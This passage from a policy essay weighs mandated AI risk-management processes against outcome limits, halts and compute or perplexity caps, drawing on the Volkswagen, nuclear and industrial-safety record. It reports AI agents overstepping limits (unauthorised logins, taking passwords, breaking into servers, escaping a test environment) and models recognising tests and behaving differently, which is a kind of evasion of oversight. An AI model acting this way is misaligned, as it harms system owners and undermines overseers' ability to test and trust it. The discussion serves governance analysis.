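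Enforcing the substance of the process did more good than enforcing the paperwork, which supports the defenders. However, inspectors did not choose firms for each kind of citation at random, and firms with bad recent records tend to improve anyway. Inspectors also cited the more important failures in only about 5% of inspections, which weakens the case for relying on a mandate alone.

Even a testable version of the reply doesn't solve the policy problem. Medical researchers distinguish between how well a treatment works when patients take it as directed and how well it works when doctors prescribe it to ordinary patients, some of whom forget to take it. Similarly, legislators can require a process but can't guarantee that firms will carry it out properly. If firms usually respond by filling in forms, that response is part of the requirement's effect, and results from the few enthusiasts who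 carry out the process properly are a poor guide to what a law will achieve.

The Nimrod and Ontario cases are evidence only against the claim that a risk-management process is sufficient, which its defenders do not make. The studies that found less harm do not prove that a process is necessary, because they compare organisations that had to do more with organisations that did less, and none includes a group with no systematic way of looking for hazards. Factories outside the 14 states had engineers and maintenance records, and surgical teams checked their patients before they had checklists.

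### What carries over to frontier AI

Coglianese and Crum cite the pollution and juice studies to support planning rules for AI, but add that such rules never guarantee good results. The comparison is useful, but planning was more likely to succeed in those industries than in frontier AI, and its success was easier to see.

Most of the hazards were already known. Food scientists had understood pasteurisation for more than a century before the juice rule, and surgeons knew that antibiotics prevent infections. The process mainly made people apply a known remedy every time. AI developers also have some problems with known remedies. For instance, a checklist item for confirming that a test environment has no route to the internet would have been well worth including before Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. But nobody yet has a reliable method for making an agent honest, so developers can't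 use a checklist to ensure that they apply one.

Stavins and Miller express the same limit in economic terms. In their model, planning rules are most useful when regulators can easily observe a firm's planning effort but not how much risk the firm removes, and when more planning effort reduces risk. In frontier AI, the amount of risk removed is clearly hard to observe. For some hazards, it is uncertain whether extra effort reduces risk much, and the other conditions depend on this one. An observer could easily count the pages of a safety report but would need more skill to judge whether the testers were any good.

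Bennear also had some 31,000 plants to compare, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. Suppose six of them have to follow a process, and the six that don't each have one major accident every ten years. If the process cuts that rate by 30%, researchers would need to observe about 150 accidents in the group without the process to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Six developers would take about 250 years to have that many accidents.

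It is also hard to measure whether required processes prevent the worst accidents in offshore oil and gas. Britain introduced safety-case rules for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, and the United States required offshore operators to have safety management systems after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. In 2015, Carrigan and Harrington still considered it too early to judge from data how well such rules manage drilling risks. The National Academies suggest that regulators track near misses and other precursors to see whether their rules are having an effect, but warn that these precursors may not correlate closely enough with major accidents to serve as enforceable limits.

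In AI, precursors are much more common than disasters. Without its fix, Alder's office agent would have made about three unauthorised logins a day. A study of ordinary misconduct by agents could therefore be practical, provided that the firms being compared look equally hard for it. Requiring developers to report only "critical" incidents could distort the results, much as the reporting threshold distorted the Massachusetts figures. Unlike factories, some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

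Companies that use AI agents would be easier to study than the few that develop them. Thousands of hospitals, banks and law firms may run agents built on the same few models, and a regulator with too few inspectors to visit them all could choose which to inspect at random, as California did. It could then compare the agents' unauthorised actions at inspected and uninspected firms, using logs that the firms had not graded themselves. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 won't allow this comparison, because they will cover every large frontier developer.

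## Could limits on results, or on building AI at all, do without process?

A regulator that could reliably count unauthorised actions by AI agents might not need to examine how a firm manages its risks. It could set a maximum and penalise any firm whose agents exceeded it. A regulator could also forbid developers to build the most dangerous systems. Either approach might prevent harm even at a firm that never looked for hazards, which challenges the claim that process is necessary.

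### Limits that an outsider can test

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a 2025 report by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, a government agency commonly decides how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors return to check. AI developers mostly set their own limits, which are often vague.

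If a regulator set a limit of 1 unauthorised login per 100,000 tasks for every office agent, Birch, the careless firm in the earlier examples, could no longer pick a limit of 100. An independent laboratory could open an ordinary customer account, build a mock office and run 500 trials in which Birch's agent is refused access while a password is within reach. That is the same as the number of written questions Birch asked. If this situation arises in 5% of real tasks, an agent at the legal limit would fail 0.02% of the trials, while Birch's agent would fail 0.8%. A laboratory that rejected any agent with two or more failures would reject Birch's about 91% of the time, and would wrongly reject an agent at the limit about 0.5% of the time.

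The laboratory could do this without reading Birch's files, and the regulator could take the agent off the market even if nobody at Birch understood the problem. So the developer's own process is not strictly necessary for common harms that somebody has already named.

Some process is still necessary, but much of it moves to the laboratory, which has to record the version, the conditions and the results. If Birch changed the system prompt the next morning, the results would no longer apply to the product it sold. Birch would have to report its changes, or the laboratory would have to keep testing. Someone also has to log real use to get the 5% figure. Clearing an agent takes far more work than catching a bad one. At the same 5%, a firm would need about 15,000 clean trials to show that its agent met the limit.

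A failed test also leaves the cause unknown. A regulator can withdraw an agent without finding out why it takes passwords, but an engineer has to find out why in order to repair it.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

US rules limited most new diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Regulators checked this in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesels with software that monitored the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure for signs of the test. The pollution controls worked fully only when the software detected the test.

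The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the laboratory test run by California's air regulator.

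Regulators could ask Volkswagen to explain the difference because both sets of results were on record. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update in December 2014. California tested updated cars the next year and found that they still emitted too much. Regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the cars' software did.

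Manufacturers have to declare any software that weakens the pollution controls, but Volkswagen left this software out of its applications, so its paperwork did not reveal the cheating. Because the omission was itself a violation, the duty to document helped regulators prove the offence after road tests had exposed it. Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 guilty plea that employees had also deleted thousands of documents once they expected an investigation.

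The Volkswagen case supports required results in one respect, because regulators had a numerical limit to hold the company to. A rule that only required the company to manage its emissions risks would have given them less to enforce. But the cars had been on sale for about five years before anyone published the road results, and the researchers found the problem while looking for something else. A government relying on required results would need to pay for routine tests under real conditions.

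This would be harder for AI. Anyone can rent a car and drive it, but outsiders can't rent a model that a developer uses only internally, as OpenAI was using the models that broke into Hugging Face. Somebody at Volkswagen also had to write the code that recognised a test, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

### Disasters too rare to count

Nuclear regulators set limits on the probability of severe accidents. According to Behrens and Özcan, US operators must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the risk of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. France's limit for core damage is stricter, at 1 in 100,000.

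Nobody can confirm these figures by watching reactors. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that core damage happens less than once per 10,000 reactor-years would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a case. The US has about 94 reactors, so this would take more than 300 years.

Engineers calculate the risk instead. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, all its backup generators fail in 1 of every 1,000 outages, and the remaining emergency pump fails in 1 of every 20 of those cases. This sequence would be expected 0.03 × 0.001 × 0.05 times a year, or 1.5 times in a million years. The engineers add up the rates of all the sequences they can identify and compare the total with the limit.

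The inputs come from maintenance logs, equipment tests and reports of past failures, and the total is too low if the engineers miss a sequence. So a required result for a rare disaster depends heavily on a risk-management process, and an outside laboratory with a customer account could not replace that process. Britain relies even less on fixed numbers. Its nuclear operators write safety cases to show that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it is worth, and the regulator judges each case separately.

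AI developers cannot yet do the kind of risk calculation used for nuclear plants well. Engineers can measure how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody can divide a language model into parts like these. If a law set a limit of one AI catastrophe in a million years, a developer could at present meet it only by guessing at the risk or by not building the model.

### The argument for not building

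The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* as the personal views of its authors, Collman, Rogero and Brewer. The paper starts from a difference between AI and a bridge. A bridge may collapse and kill people, but its builders know roughly how bad the worst case is. Developers of frontier AI don't know this about their systems, and some of them talk about human extinction.

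Developers usually list the ways a model could cause a disaster and watch for early signs of each. Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows what the list leaves out. They compare the problem to a minefield, where people have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they cannot yet detect. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that most of the companies attempted to avoid the hazards they could detect, but almost none attempted to avoid those they could not yet detect.

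Gaps matter more when something is searching for them. If a burglar tries every door in a building, locking 99% of them does not stop 99% of break-ins. Collman and colleagues think the same could apply to an AI system that is very good at finding exceptions. They add that a capability test shows the minimum a model can do, so a developer that treats a low score as the maximum may never apply the stronger safeguards.

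Collman and colleagues cite highly persuasive AI as one example. Anthropic's March 2025 framework left it out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a developer could justify leaving out a risk by showing that it was small, but not by saying that it was poorly understood. The same framework also dropped an earlier commitment to plan financially for a pause in training.

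They conclude from this that developers should estimate the total risk, including risks nobody has identified, and stop any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. They also think it is clear without a detailed assessment that building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster.

A developer that estimates total risk needs a more demanding process than the existing ones, with probabilities before and after each safeguard. The case for not building superintelligence, however, depends on developers not understanding the system, which they can know without discovering a particular hazard.

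Someone might accept that developers are ignorant and still reject the conclusion, because ignorance alone does not show that disaster is the most likely outcome. Collman and colleagues assert this claim more than they argue for it. A smaller probability could still justify a halt if the harm were extinction, but the decision would then depend on how small the probability is and on what people would lose by waiting. This is why Collman and colleagues want developers to publish their estimates. They accept that critics would call the numbers wrong, and consider that a benefit because others could then see and dispute the beliefs behind the decision to continue.

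A halt would also leave existing systems in use. AI agents already doing office work in law firms would still come across locked folders and passwords left in the open, and someone would still have to find and correct what they did wrong.

### Checking that nobody is building

A halt to AI development needs inspection to make sure that the less cautious developers stop too. Inspectors could count chips, measure the electricity that data centres use and examine logs of large training runs. They would not have to understand models or read risk registers to do this.

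How well this works depends on how much computing a dangerous model requires. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. They would reach 10^25 in 29 days. Each time developers learn to build an equally capable model with less computing, inspectors have to look for smaller and shorter projects.

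This is already happening. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) had warned that lawmakers were tying their rules to the scale of training just as companies were turning to other ways of raising capability, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

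Verifying a halt therefore takes records and repeated review, and the threshold needs revising as methods change. That is a process, but its purpose is to detect forbidden projects. A developer could comply with the halt without ever assessing a hazard.

### A speed limit for AI

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed something between a halt and a required result. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits to a measured quantity. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improve.

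The quantity is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so both fall as predictions improve. Developers measure them after pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, but before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and behaving well.

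Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because OpenAI published its own loss figures at some commercial cost, and a shared limit needs a shared measure. Still, the proposal did not yet limit anything, because it gave no number.

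Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

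| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he argued that a developer could change its training, at almost no cost, to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. For instance, if the agreed test used computer code, a developer might leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. Unlike Volkswagen, which had to hide illegal software in its cars, a developer could do this through ordinary decisions about what to train on. An inspector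 would need detailed training records to argue that the developer had cheated.

Finally, Kaplan objects that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related concern, that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer one measure to another, but the o3 figures support Kaplan whatever his motives. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raised two of the same difficulties before Kaplan did. The measure leaves out at least half of what makes models capable, and different developers'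 scores are hard to compare because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides up text.

A flawed cap could still slow AI progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). At that pace, a year's progress would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, and treats this slowdown as the most that a cap could achieve, since developers would work harder on everything the cap left out.

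Kaplan proposes measuring three things in addition to loss: capability after all training, ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposes placing outside auditors in the companies to check the results. These additions would make the limit harder to game, but they would also bring back much of the process that limiting a single number seemed to avoid.

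A waiting period does not require measuring a model's capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. An inspector could enforce this with records of when training ended and who used the model afterwards. But a wait makes a model safer only if somebody uses the time to look for problems, and 14 days is short when Anthropic took about seven months to recognise an intrusion by one of its models. The headings in Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, list risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators among Amodei's other principles for legislation, so he evidently does not see the wait as a substitute for process.

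### Does process crowd out stronger measures?

A government could enforce a halt, a waiting period or a limit on some common harms without relying on developers to find hazards. It would need developers to find hazards if it wanted to limit rare disasters or have a system repaired after failing a test. The claim that every useful safety policy depends on a risk-management process is therefore weak.

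Some critics go further and say that process gets in the way of such limits. Companies and legislators have limited time and political capital. A law that requires developers to publish a framework is easy for them to meet and lets politicians say they have acted, so fewer people may then press for a binding limit. Researchers who spend a year improving a company's threshold for one danger can't spend that year working out how to verify a halt. Collman and colleagues suspect that competition gives developers a strong incentive to play down the total risk, and a long list of managed risks can help them do it.

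Process rules could plausibly displace stronger limits, but the evidence that they do is thin. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it, and a year later the state adopted SB 53, which requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. SB 53 did not displace the stronger bill, which had already failed. It may have made legislators less willing to try again, but that is much harder to show.

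Process can also help the case for stronger measures. Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning relies partly on what developers learned by investigating their own incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a test environment, and cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing when it argued for shared limits. If the companies had not noticed and recorded these failures, people who want a halt would have less evidence.

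Defenders of process also reply that nobody can yet state the required results well enough. Even the simple limit on office agents has this problem. At 1 unauthorised login per 100,000 tasks, an agent that handles 50,000 tasks a day is allowed one every two days. If its use grows to 50 million tasks a day, it is allowed 500 a day. A regulator could set a daily total instead, but might then penalise a firm because its agent is widely used. Honesty is even harder to specify, since people disagree about what counts as deception and current evaluations measure it poorly. Coglianese and Crum object to fixed rules because models and uses change too quickly, and their objection applies to limits on results too.

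The reply is persuasive about honesty and catastrophic risk, but much less so about harms that people can already define, such as breaking into a stranger's server. Regulators could start with a crude limit on those and improve it. The reply also weakens the case for process, because if nobody can state an acceptable level of risk, a firm has nothing sound to compare its risk estimates with.

Collman and colleagues would take that as a reason to stop, while defenders of process take it as a reason to keep testing and recording until someone can set better limits. Their disagreement depends largely on whether failures in the meantime will be small enough to learn from.
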